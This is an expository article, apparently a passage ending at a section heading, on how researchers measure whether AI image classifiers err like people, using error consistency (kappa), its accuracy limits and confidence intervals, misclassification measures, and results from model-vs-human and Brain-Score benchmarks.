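# Error consistency, representational similarity and brain benchmarks as tests of whether AI models generalise like people

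## What it means for a model to match people

Researchers who ask whether artificial neural networks generalise as people do draw on machine learning, psychology and neuroscience. They usually give a model and a group of people the same material, such as photographs of objects, and compare their answers, the internal activity behind those answers, or both. The simplest comparison uses accuracy, the share of items that each gets right, but this leaves out a lot, such as which items each gets wrong.

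Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, each label the same ten photographs of animals. A mislabels photographs 1 and 2, where a fence half hides the animal, and B mislabels photographs 9 and 10, which are very dark. Both score 80%, but on four of the ten photographs one is right and the other is wrong. That difference would matter to anyone choosing between them for a night-time camera. Now suppose a person labels the same photographs and gets only 1 and 2 wrong. The person also scores 80%, but only A makes its errors on the same photographs as the person. Even then, A and the person may give different wrong answers. For example, the person might label the half-hidden wolf in photograph 1 a dog, while A labels it a bear.

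"The model matches people" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the model and people are equally accurate. A stronger one is that they give the same answer to every photograph in the test, including the same mistakes. The strongest is that they would give the same answer to every possible photograph, including those no experimenter has thought of using. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. Error consistency, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same items and corrects for chance, falls between the first two claims. An experiment can settle those two for the items it tests, but the third always needs a further inference.

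A correspondence between a model and people is superficial if they agree on the tested cases but this implies nothing about other cases. In a deep correspondence, the model and people share something that produces their agreement, so it extends to untested cases.

### Decision rules and strategies

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) distinguishes a system's decision rule from its strategy. A decision rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as the label a system gives to each photograph. A strategy is the procedure that produces those outputs. The paper illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Given the list 5, 2, 8, 1, quicksort picks one number, such as 5, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort cuts the list into halves, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller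 of the two front numbers. Both return 1, 2, 5, 8, and they give matching results for any other list of numbers. They therefore have the same decision rule, and someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which algorithm was running. A procedure that shuffles the list at random will usually return something else, so it differs from them in both decision rule and strategy.

It follows that evidence from outputs is lopsided. Two systems with the same strategy should err on the same inputs, so a clear difference in their errors counts against a shared strategy. Matching errors do not establish one. As Geirhos and colleagues put it, similar errors are a necessary condition for similar strategies and not a sufficient one. (With people the necessary condition is a loose one, because the same person may label the same blurry photograph differently on another day.)

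Zenon Pylyshyn, a philosopher and psychologist, called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm on the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues nonetheless class it as "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition, citing studies in which it no longer matched people once experimenters slightly reworded a task in a way that changed its meaning for people. This evidence seems to support the stronger conclusion that Centaur and people are not even weakly equivalent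 on the reworded tasks, since they respond differently to the same inputs.

"Same strategy" is also less definite than "same decision rule". Two decision rules are the same if they give the same output for every input, but to say whether two procedures are the same, somebody has to decide which differences count. For example, it is unclear whether Quicksort with the first number as its pivot is the same algorithm as Quicksort with the last. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) doubts that there is one right criterion, and remarks that some of the candidates rest on subjective notions. Richardson and colleagues respond to a version of this difficulty by comparing processes in less detail. They think a language model and a brain are unlikely to run the same algorithm and don't need to, so they ask whether the two share seven features of process, including trial and revision, and feedback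 from the material at hand. Other researchers would choose a different level of detail. A claim that a model uses a human strategy is therefore incomplete unless it states the level of description at which the two agree.

Deep correspondence can mean that a model and people share a decision rule, or that they share a strategy. A shared decision rule is enough for shared generalisation, because sharing a rule means agreeing on every input it covers. A shared strategy is a stronger claim, and it is the one that matters to a psychologist who wants the model to explain how people recognise a wolf. Someone who only wants to work alongside the model often doesn't need a shared strategy. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) take this view of teams of people and AI systems. They think it is enough for the results of generalisation to agree,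 whatever the process.

However, nobody can check a decision rule on every input, so evidence about what goes on inside a model is useful even to someone who cares only about behaviour. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while using different internal algorithms and representations, and that these internal differences lead to later differences in generalisation. On that view, a model's strategy is worth studying as a clue to how its decision rule treats untested inputs.

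### Inductive bias

Two learners can agree on everything they were taught and disagree afterwards, because more than one rule can fit the same examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least two rules therefore fit every picture, one based on shape and the other on location. If the network is then shown a star at the top left, the shape rule gives "star" but the location rule gives "moon".

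People go by shape, but the network had learned the location rule, so its performance fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between location and category. The location rule was consistent with every training picture. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. In a neural network, it comes from several places, including the architecture and the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. The network in the toy problem could learn the location rule because its architecture connected every pixel to every unit in the first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned that rule.

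For one idealised kind of learner the strength of such a preference has a formula. Singular learning theory, a framework due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters in the light of the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to compare two competing solutions, u and v. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is approximately

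n(L_v − L_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n,

where L is a solution's average loss on the training data (how badly it fits) and λ measures its complexity, with lower values for simpler solutions. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term vanishes and complexity alone decides. With a thousand examples and a difference of 2 in λ, the odds come to roughly 1,000², or a million to one, in favour of the simpler solution. When examples are few, a simpler solution can win even if it fits somewhat worse. Practical training does not follow the Bayesian recipe exactly, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that it need not find the most probable parameters. Nor does anything in λ guarantee that the simpler solution is the one people would choose.

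The star at the top left is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it differs systematically from the pictures the network trained on. Ordinary tests leave out such inputs because developers typically split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set. The two sets therefore resemble each other, and a rule that exploits an accidental feature of the collection works on both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

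Comparing models with people is also more informative on OOD inputs. Good image classifiers and human observers both get nearly everything right on ordinary photographs, so there are few errors to compare. Outlines, silhouettes and pictures with misleading textures produce more errors.

### Why alignment needs the right generalisation

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Much of it relies on human judgements as training data, and these cover only a small part of what a system will encounter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this problem for reward models, which are networks that learn from human feedback to score a system's behaviour and provide its training signal. Developers cannot train a reward model on all possible outcomes, so its inductive bias has to make it generalise appropriately to the rest. There is no reason to expect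 this by default. Many modern networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so their reward estimates tend towards plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme, unlike most people's approval.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post based on work with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at OpenAI, argues explicitly for relying on human generalisation. Developers can train a model only on questions that people are able to answer, but they want to use it on others. Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. "A large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "many white pixels in the lower half" then fit the labels equally well. A network may well learn to identify huskies by the white pixels, whereas a person would still recognise a husky on grass. To make use of this human judgement, the post proposes searching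 for written instructions that people find plausible and that also fit the labelled photographs, having people use those instructions to label new photographs, and training a model to imitate them. It presents this as a research proposal with serious open questions, including whether text can hold everything that a vision network learns.

The same post warns that a model might give the answer a person would give even when it has the information for a better one. It therefore takes "as people would" to mean how people would answer if they had learned from all the data the model has seen. No experiment can observe these better-informed people, so every comparison with actual participants uses the participants as stand-ins.

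*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) rejects the goal more broadly. It argues that fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour builds human biases into them and confines scientific discovery to human-centred perspectives. This is a fair objection to treating human likeness as good in itself, since a tumour detector that copied radiologists' oversights would be worse for it. The objection is weaker when the system is meant to learn a human judgement, such as which actions people would find acceptable, because a system that generalises from the training examples in ways people would not has failed to learn that judgement.

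### What the tests compare

A model's agreement with people means little without a measure of how well people agree with one another, called the human ceiling. If two people give the same label to 70% of a set of blurred pictures, a model that agrees with each of them on 68% is doing about as well as another person would, so its score should be compared with 70% rather than 100%. Despite the name, a model can score above the ceiling. Suppose that on every picture 80% of people answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A score above the ceiling may therefore mean only that the model's answers are less noisy than a person's.

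Tests of whether a model matches people fall into three groups. One group compares which items the model and people get wrong, and sometimes which wrong answers they give. These tests require only outputs, so researchers can apply them to any system that can answer the test items.

Another family of tests compares representations. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces, such as the list of numbers a network's units take on when it processes a photograph. Researchers can check whether the network's patterns for a dog and a wolf are closer together than its patterns for a dog and a car, and whether people judge the similarities in the same way. Part of the motivation comes from alignment. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a system has to represent a situation in the terms people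 use before it can reliably infer what they value. For example, an observer who sees a walker go around a flower bed, without knowing that she regards it as off limits, may conclude that she likes long walks. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) makes the more cautious claim that human-like representations help a system learn human values but are not enough on their own.

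The remaining family of tests uses brain recordings. Researchers measure the responses of neurons or brain regions while people or monkeys look at pictures, fit a mapping from the model's internal activity to those responses, and check how well the mapping predicts responses to pictures not used in the fitting. Brain-Score, a public platform, ranks models on such measures and on measures of behaviour.

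## How to measure whether two observers err on the same items

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Its results are usually averages, such as the share of faint tones that listeners detect. In the 1960s David Green, who studied hearing, argued that a theory should also predict a person's response to each stimulus. He called this "molecular" psychophysics, in contrast to "molar" work with totals, and he expected accuracy to stop being a useful measure once models of perception were good enough. Geirhos and colleagues applied his idea to image classifiers, which by then were about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs.

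Their measure, error consistency, needs only a record of which images each observer (a person or a model) got right and which wrong. Both observers must respond to the same images, but the order can differ. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant because people tire. If all participants saw the images in the same order, they would all make extra errors on the last few, and their records would agree for a reason unrelated to the images.

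### Correcting for chance

The obvious thing to count is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. This observed agreement depends heavily on accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors have nothing to do with each other, still agree on 90.5% of the images. For unrelated observers with accuracies p1 and p2, the agreement to expect by chance is

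p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2),

where the first term is the probability that both are right and the second the probability that both are wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), introduced in 1960, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree when they sort items into categories. Here the categories are "right" and "wrong". κ is 1 if two observers agree on every image, 0 if they agree as often as unrelated observers would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

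Suppose a person and two models label the same 200 images, and each gets 150 right. If any two of them made errors independently, they would on average both be right on 112.5 images and both wrong on 12.5, so chance agreement is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%.

| | Person and model A | Person and model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 116 | 128 |
| Only the person right | 34 | 22 |
| Only the model right | 34 | 22 |
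| Both wrong | 16 | 28 |
| Observed agreement | 66% | 78% |
| κ | 0.09 | 0.41 |

For model A, κ is (0.66 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.09. For model B, it is (0.78 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.41. The two models are equally accurate, but model B's errors fall far more often on images the person finds difficult.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, make this reading exact by rewriting κ for a model compared with a panel of people. For each image, they take the share of the panel that got it right. κ is then twice the covariance between that share and the model's score on the image (1 for right, 0 for wrong), divided by 1 − chance. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a positive κ means that the model tends to do better on the images that more people get right. Two models with the same accuracy can have different values of κ, because κ depends on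 which images they get wrong.

### κ as a rate of copying

A κ of 0.41 is hard to picture. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by imagining a second observer who sometimes copies the first. On each image, with probability c, the second observer copies whether the first was right or wrong, but not the label itself. Otherwise, the second observer responds independently.

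Their first proposition is that if the two observers are equally accurate, κ equals c, the proportion of images on which one copies the other's result. On the copied images they always agree, and on the rest they agree at the chance rate, so observed agreement is c + (1 − c) × chance. Subtracting chance leaves c × (1 − chance), and dividing by 1 − chance leaves c. Model B therefore agrees with the person as often as if it had copied the person's result on 41% of the images and responded independently on the rest. For model A the figure is 9%.

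The second proposition covers unequal accuracies. There κ equals c multiplied by a mismatch factor. If p1 is the accuracy of the observer being copied, the factor is

(1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²) / (1 − chance).

The factor is 1 when the two observers are equally accurate, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. It is also 1 whenever the copied observer is right exactly half the time, regardless of the other's accuracy.

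The copying observer gives κ a concrete interpretation, although networks don't really copy from the participants. It also lets researchers simulate data with any κ they choose, which is useful when planning an experiment.

### How accuracy limits κ

κ still depends on accuracy, even after correcting for chance. Suppose the person gets 150 of the 200 images right, as before, but a new model gets 190 right. They agree most often if all 10 of the model's errors are among the person's 50, which gives agreement on 160 images, or 80%. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 72.5%. So κ cannot exceed (0.80 − 0.725) / 0.275, or about 0.27, even when the person gets wrong every image that the model gets wrong.

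Calculating κ for the copying observer gives the same answer. If a person errs on a quarter of the images, a model that copies that person will err on at least a quarter of the images it copies. A model that errs on only 5% of all images can therefore have copied at most 20% of them. The mismatch factor is 0.375 / 0.275, or 1.36, so κ is 0.2 × 1.36, or 0.27. If the person copies the model instead, the factor is 0.35 and the person can copy up to 79% of the images, which also gives a κ of 0.27. Because the same κ corresponds to very different rates of copying depending on who copies whom, it is better not to interpret κ as a rate when the accuracies differ.

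The limit tightens quickly as a model pulls away from a person who is right 75% of the time:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row holds for any partner who makes some errors. If the model is always right, it agrees with the person on exactly the images the person gets right. When the person is right 75% of the time, observed agreement is therefore 75%. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, which is also 75%, so κ is 0. If both are perfect, κ is zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because there are no errors to compare. κ is also 0 when one observer is always wrong and the other is sometimes right.

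Two observers who are each about 84% accurate also have a chance agreement of 72.5%, but their κ can reach 1. Readers therefore need both accuracies to work out the upper limit, because κ and the chance agreement aren't enough. κ also has a lower limit, which is −0.33 when both observers are 75% accurate. It can reach −1 only if both are right half the time.

This matters particularly when comparing people with models. Klein and colleagues point out that people usually have similar accuracies to one another, while models are often much better or much worse than people on the same distorted images. Because of this difference in accuracy alone, pairs of people can be expected to score higher than pairs of a person and a model. Leaving out the conditions with a large mismatch would make the models' scores no longer comparable, because the conditions left out would differ from model to model.

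### How many images an experiment needs

A κ computed from 200 images is an estimate, and a different 200 would have given a different value. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by resampling the existing one. A computer draws 200 images at random with replacement from the original 200, keeping both observers' results with each image, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It computes κ for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values gives the 95% confidence interval. Athreya and Malladi recompute chance agreement in every draw, which is necessary because the observers' accuracies are estimates too.

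For the example above, a standard large-sample approximation gives an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.24 for model A and 0.27 to 0.56 for model B. Model A's agreement with the person could well be chance. To test this directly, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of unrelated observers whose accuracies are plausible given the data, and count how often a pair reaches a κ at least as far from zero as the real one. For model A, nearly one pair in five would do so.

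The intervals shrink slowly, because their width falls with the square root of the number of trials (a trial is one response to one image). In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which they note is about the size of the whole difference between human–human and human–model consistency in a well-known benchmark. At 1,000 trials it would be a little over 0.12 wide. The bootstrap is also biased when there are few trials and an observer is nearly always right. Some of the redrawn sets then contain no errors by that observer, so κ is 0 in each of them and the estimates come out too low.

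Their rule of thumb is at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracies of around 75% and not above 90%. This is a compromise, and it is demanding for human participants. They also recommend that people be right on half the images, because the mismatch factor is then 1 and κ equals the rate of copying for any model. That makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the limit that unequal accuracies place on it. If people are right on 50% of the images and a model on 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.10. It seems more useful, where possible, to choose images on which people and models are about equally accurate.

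When two models see the same images, their scores rise and fall together across resampled image sets, so bootstrapping the difference in scores is more sensitive than checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. A bootstrap over images treats the participants as fixed, so its interval shows how κ might change with other images but not with other people.

### Which wrong answer, and how sure

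Error consistency uses only "right" and "wrong". If two observers err on the same 50 images out of 100 and never once give the same wrong label, κ is still 1. (Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, illustrate this with two models that are always wrong, but for those κ is undefined.)

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) describe two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Most people would trust the first more, even though both systems could be right and wrong on the same items. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students miss the same question, we learn little about what they have in common. But if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding,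 or the questions may be ambiguous.

They propose two measures. *Misclassification agreement* is Cohen's kappa calculated on the labels the observers gave to the images they both got wrong. In the example above, the person and model B are both wrong on 28 images. Suppose each of them calls 14 of these "cat" and 14 "dog", and they give the same label on 20. They agree on 71%, chance agreement is 50%, and misclassification agreement is 0.43. The measure's weakness is that it uses little data. Model A and the person are both wrong on only 16 images, and two unrelated observers with 95% accuracy would both be wrong on one image in 400.

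*Class-level error similarity* compares how two observers' wrong labels are distributed within each true category, whether or not the errors fall on the same images. For example, people who mislabel a bear might say "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 30%, while a model says "dog" 20% of the time and "truck" 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. The similarity is 1 / (1 + total), where the total is the sum of the divergences for all categories, each weighted by the number of errors in that category. The measure needs only a table of true against given labels, so researchers can apply it to old studies that published nothing else. But two observers can mislabel bears in the same way and still err on different images. Because the weights are counts rather than proportions, a larger test set with the same pattern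 of errors yields a lower similarity, so scores from different test sets are not comparable.

Both measures treat any two different labels as equally different, so neither fully captures what makes the bear example persuasive. "Cat" seems a better wrong answer than "book" because cats are more like bears, but if a person calls the bear a dog, the two answers count as equally bad matches. The system that labels the bear "cat" scores higher only if people tend to do the same.

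Xu and colleagues compared the measures on 14 sets of distorted images with responses from both people and models. Many pairs of observers had high κ and low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly distorted images where both observers did poorly. Other pairs had very low κ and medium to high misclassification agreement, mostly where accuracy was high. The two measures are therefore not substitutes, and each is weakest in a different range of accuracy.

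The other thing missing from κ is confidence. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to every option. Goel and colleagues describe two models that give the two options of a question 49% and 51%, and 51% and 49%. They are nearly identical, but if each simply picks its favourite, one is right and the other wrong. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, replaces observed agreement with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For this question that is almost exactly 50%. Chance agreement changes to match. If the models give the correct option average probabilities q1 and q2, and every question has k options, it is

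q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) / (k − 1).

The second term is smaller than in κ because the measure counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. With two options and no uncertainty, the measure reduces to κ.

This measure can give identical models a low score. If two identical models assign 50% to each option on every two-option question, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 50%, so they score 0. A low score can therefore mean that the models are unsure rather than different. The measure is also harder to apply to people, because a participant normally gives one answer and no probabilities. Giving the chosen option a probability of 1 still lets the measure tell different wrong answers apart, but it loses the information about confidence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025)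 uses a different alternative to single answers. It estimates the graded evidence behind each choice from internal activity and correlates those estimates between observers.

### What high and low values can establish

A high κ does not establish that two observers share a strategy. On a test with 100 clear photographs and 100 images of pure noise, with 16 labels to choose from, any two competent observers will get all the clear ones right and guess on the rest. They will both be right or both be wrong on about 94% of the images, chance agreement is about 50%, and κ comes out at 0.88. All they need to have in common is the ability to recognise a clear photograph. Xu and colleagues make the more general point that a high κ may only mean that the test contains few images on which one observer would succeed and the other fail.

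Some benchmarks compute κ separately for each level of distortion and then average the results. This removes the crudest form of the problem but not all of it, because images at the same level also differ in how clearly they show the object. A small, half-hidden bear, for example, is hard to recognise for almost any procedure that uses the image.

A low κ does not rule out a shared strategy, at least between people, because their responses are noisy. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies that two decision makers are not using the same strategy, but this holds only for observers without noise who receive the same information. Suppose that half the images are easy, so that a person gets each of them right with probability 95%, and half are hard, with probability 55%. Average accuracy is 75%. Now take two people who have these same probabilities on the same images,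 and whose errors on any given image are independent. Their responses are indistinguishable from those of one such person tested twice, yet they are both right or both wrong on only 70.5% of images, which gives a κ of 0.21.

Unequal accuracy can have an even larger effect. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, counting the shape as the right answer. The average κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, was 0.068. But people chose the shape on about 78% of the pictures and the network on 18%, and at those accuracies κ cannot exceed about 0.12. The low value is therefore mostly a result of the gap in accuracy. Going by texture where people go by shape is still a large difference in behaviour, but the accuracies already show it, and κ adds little.

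For these reasons, a κ between a model and people is only informative alongside both accuracies and the human ceiling. That ceiling can be low and vary widely between pairs of people. In Athreya and Malladi's analysis of ten people's responses to 80 black silhouettes of objects, the average κ over the 45 pairs of people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some of this spread must be sampling error, since there were only 80 images. Even so, a ceiling estimated from only two or three participants could easily have been far from 0.489.

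They also tested whether a model has an unfair advantage from being scored against the average of ten people instead of one noisy individual. They scored each person against the average of the other nine and got 0.487, practically the same as before, which rules out an advantage from averaging the people. A model can still benefit from being less noisy than people. In the example with easy and hard images, a model that always gets the easy ones right, and always gets the same half of the hard ones right, has a κ of 0.27 with each person, above the 0.21 that people reach with each other. The check could not have detected this benefit, because each person scored was still as noisy as before.

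On some tasks, agreement among people sets a ceiling too low to leave much room for comparison with a model. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) uses a task in which people decide whether two shapes seen from different angles are the same object. The model did not capture people's errors, but error consistency between groups of participants was itself weak, though above chance, so there was little consistency for the model to capture.

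A common remedy is to divide the model's κ by the ceiling, as Brain-Score does for each experimental condition. This puts conditions with different ceilings on one scale, but it magnifies the uncertainty. If the interval around the model's κ is 0.2 wide, the interval around the ratio is 0.4 wide when the ceiling is 0.5 and 2 wide when the ceiling is 0.1. Neither width allows for error in the ceiling itself.

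## What comparisons of human and model errors have found

### The 2020 experiment

The first results with error consistency came in 2020, when Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oldest network was AlexNet, from 2012. The human responses came from an earlier experiment, in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

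The experimenters had made three kinds of altered picture: 160 silhouettes, with the outlines of objects filled in black; 160 line drawings, made with an edge detector; and 1,280 cue conflicts, in which the shape is the right answer and the texture misleads, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks choose among 1,000 narrow ImageNet classes, including many breeds of dog, so the experimenters averaged a network's probabilities over all the classes in each broader category and took the category with the highest average as its answer.

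These are the average values of κ on the cue conflicts:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

A seventeenth network, CORnet-S, was modelled on the primate visual system and is recurrent, meaning that activity can pass through the same layer more than once. It did very well on Brain-Score, and its designers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. Surprisingly, it agreed with people no better than ResNet-50, a standard network without recurrence, and slightly less than AlexNet did. Its highest κ with any person was below the lowest κ between two people. Its errors closely matched those of ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.711. Each network went by shape on about 18% of the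 pictures, and at that accuracy, this κ means that they were both right or both wrong on about 91% of them.

The ordinary networks also made errors similar to each other's, whatever their design. The highest κ, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different families. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks use fairly similar strategies and that people very likely use a different one.

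The low κ between people and networks is weaker support for the second half of that conclusion than it seems, because large differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. ResNet-50's κ with people could be at most about 0.12 on the cue conflicts and about 0.05 on the line drawings, where people were right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 14%. Only the silhouettes allowed a much higher κ, up to about 0.55, because people got 75% right and ResNet-50 54%. The silhouettes were also the only altered pictures on which networks with better ImageNet accuracy had a higher κ with people. Some of that rise may come from accuracy alone, since the limit climbs from about 0.19 for the least accurate network to 0.59 for the most accurate.

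Training could change the result. Networks trained on pictures with swapped textures relied more on shape. A network that went by shape in 81% of its decisions reached a κ of 0.195 with people on the cue-conflict images, compared with 0.066 for one that did so in 20.5%. The first network was presumably also right more often, which would have raised the highest κ it could reach.

### Seventeen experiments and fifty-two models

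*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) turned this kind of comparison into a public benchmark, model-vs-human, and tested 52 models on it. Twelve of its 17 experiments distort photographs, for example with noise or inverted colours, usually at several strengths. The other five use sketches, stylised pictures, line drawings, silhouettes and cue conflicts. Each experiment typically had four to six participants, who again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise. The short display was meant to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass, because it leaves the brain little time for feedback. The benchmark therefore describes human vision at a glance, and people would make fewer errors if they had more time.

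Each model receives three scores. The first is its accuracy on the altered pictures. The second is κ, averaged over people, then over distortion strengths, and then over experiments. The third is shape bias, the share of cue-conflict pictures that the model classifies by shape, counting only those where it names either the shape or the texture.

The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on the distorted pictures, and on some of the datasets their errors were also more like people's. Both results were a clear advance on 2020 but only a partial success, since people still agreed with one another much more than with any model.

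The benchmark's values of κ were published without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them by resampling the images 10,000 times and repeating the calculation each time. The gap between people and models remained, but the order of the models was less certain because each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The model ranked first was trained to match pictures with captions, using a method called CLIP.

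To test how much the ranking depends on the particular images, Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the one from each resample, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.88. Since the two shares add up to 100% and differ by 88 points, on average 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% reversed. Klein and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order. Fifty-two models make 1,326 pairs, so a typical resample reverses about 80 of them, presumably mostly pairs with similar scores. The ranking can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but a lead of one or two places means little.

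The same holds for the part of Brain-Score that uses these data. Klein and colleagues estimated intervals for its top 30 models and found that any of the top ten could be the second best. (Brain-Score does not keep the models' answers to individual images, so these intervals depend on some assumptions about them.)

More images would narrow the intervals and might settle how the models rank, but unequal accuracy would still lower κ.

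### Unequal accuracy and biased answers

Qian and colleagues re-examined the line drawings of 2020 and raised two objections. One is that unequal accuracy affects κ. When they plotted κ against the difference in accuracy between two observers, the pairs with a large difference had a low κ. They think this also explains at least part of the later improvement. Models trained on large, varied collections do better on altered pictures, so their accuracy comes closer to people's, which can raise κ without any other change.

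The other objection is that the high κ between networks could reflect a shared bias towards one answer. Suppose two networks cannot recognise line drawings and answer "clock" every time. If the 16 categories are equally common, both are right on the clocks and wrong on everything else, so κ is 1, even though the networks share only this bias and might have acquired it in quite different ways.

Something similar but milder seems to have happened in 2020. Qian and colleagues found that the networks' answers to the line drawings were heavily skewed towards some categories. They attribute this to the step that averages the probabilities of ImageNet classes. When they replaced it with a classifier fitted to each network's internal activity, the very high agreement between networks largely disappeared.

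Whether the new classifier gives the better answer is debatable. Someone who uses a network as it stands gets its skewed answers, so in that sense the skew is part of its behaviour. But the experimenters chose the averaging, and its side effects would be odd evidence of how the network recognises objects. It makes sense to count the skew when testing decision rules, but not when testing strategies.

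Qian and colleagues designed decision variable correlation to avoid both problems. They find the direction in an observer's internal activity that best separates two categories, such as cats and dogs. Each image gets a value along that direction, from clearly a cat to clearly a dog, and the measure is the correlation between two observers' values for the same images. A shared preference for "dog" shifts all the values equally, so it doesn't change the correlation. To allow for noise, they split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divide the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. If the halves correlate at 0.8 and the observers at 0.4, the corrected value is 0.5.

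They applied this to recordings from two macaque monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of objects from eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two areas involved in recognising objects. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys did, so the results did not reproduce the extreme similarity between networks found in 2020.

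Across the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Average agreement was 0.27 for the nine networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image and 0.24 for the thirteen trained on larger collections. The trend on model-vs-human was the opposite, with training on larger collections going with a higher κ.

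So the gap between networks and primates is smaller once the objections are taken into account, but it remains. On the 2020 cue-conflict images, the κ between people and ResNet-50 was about a fifth of the κ between people. Qian and colleagues also calculated κ for decisions that they decoded from monkeys and networks with the same kind of classifier. It was 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between monkeys and networks, so the second value was more than half the first.

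These figures also warrant caution. The ceiling comes from a single comparison, between two monkeys. The monkeys only watched and made no decisions, so their "decisions" are what a fitted classifier could read out of a hundred neurons. Qian and colleagues warn against extending the results to people.

### Blurring the pictures

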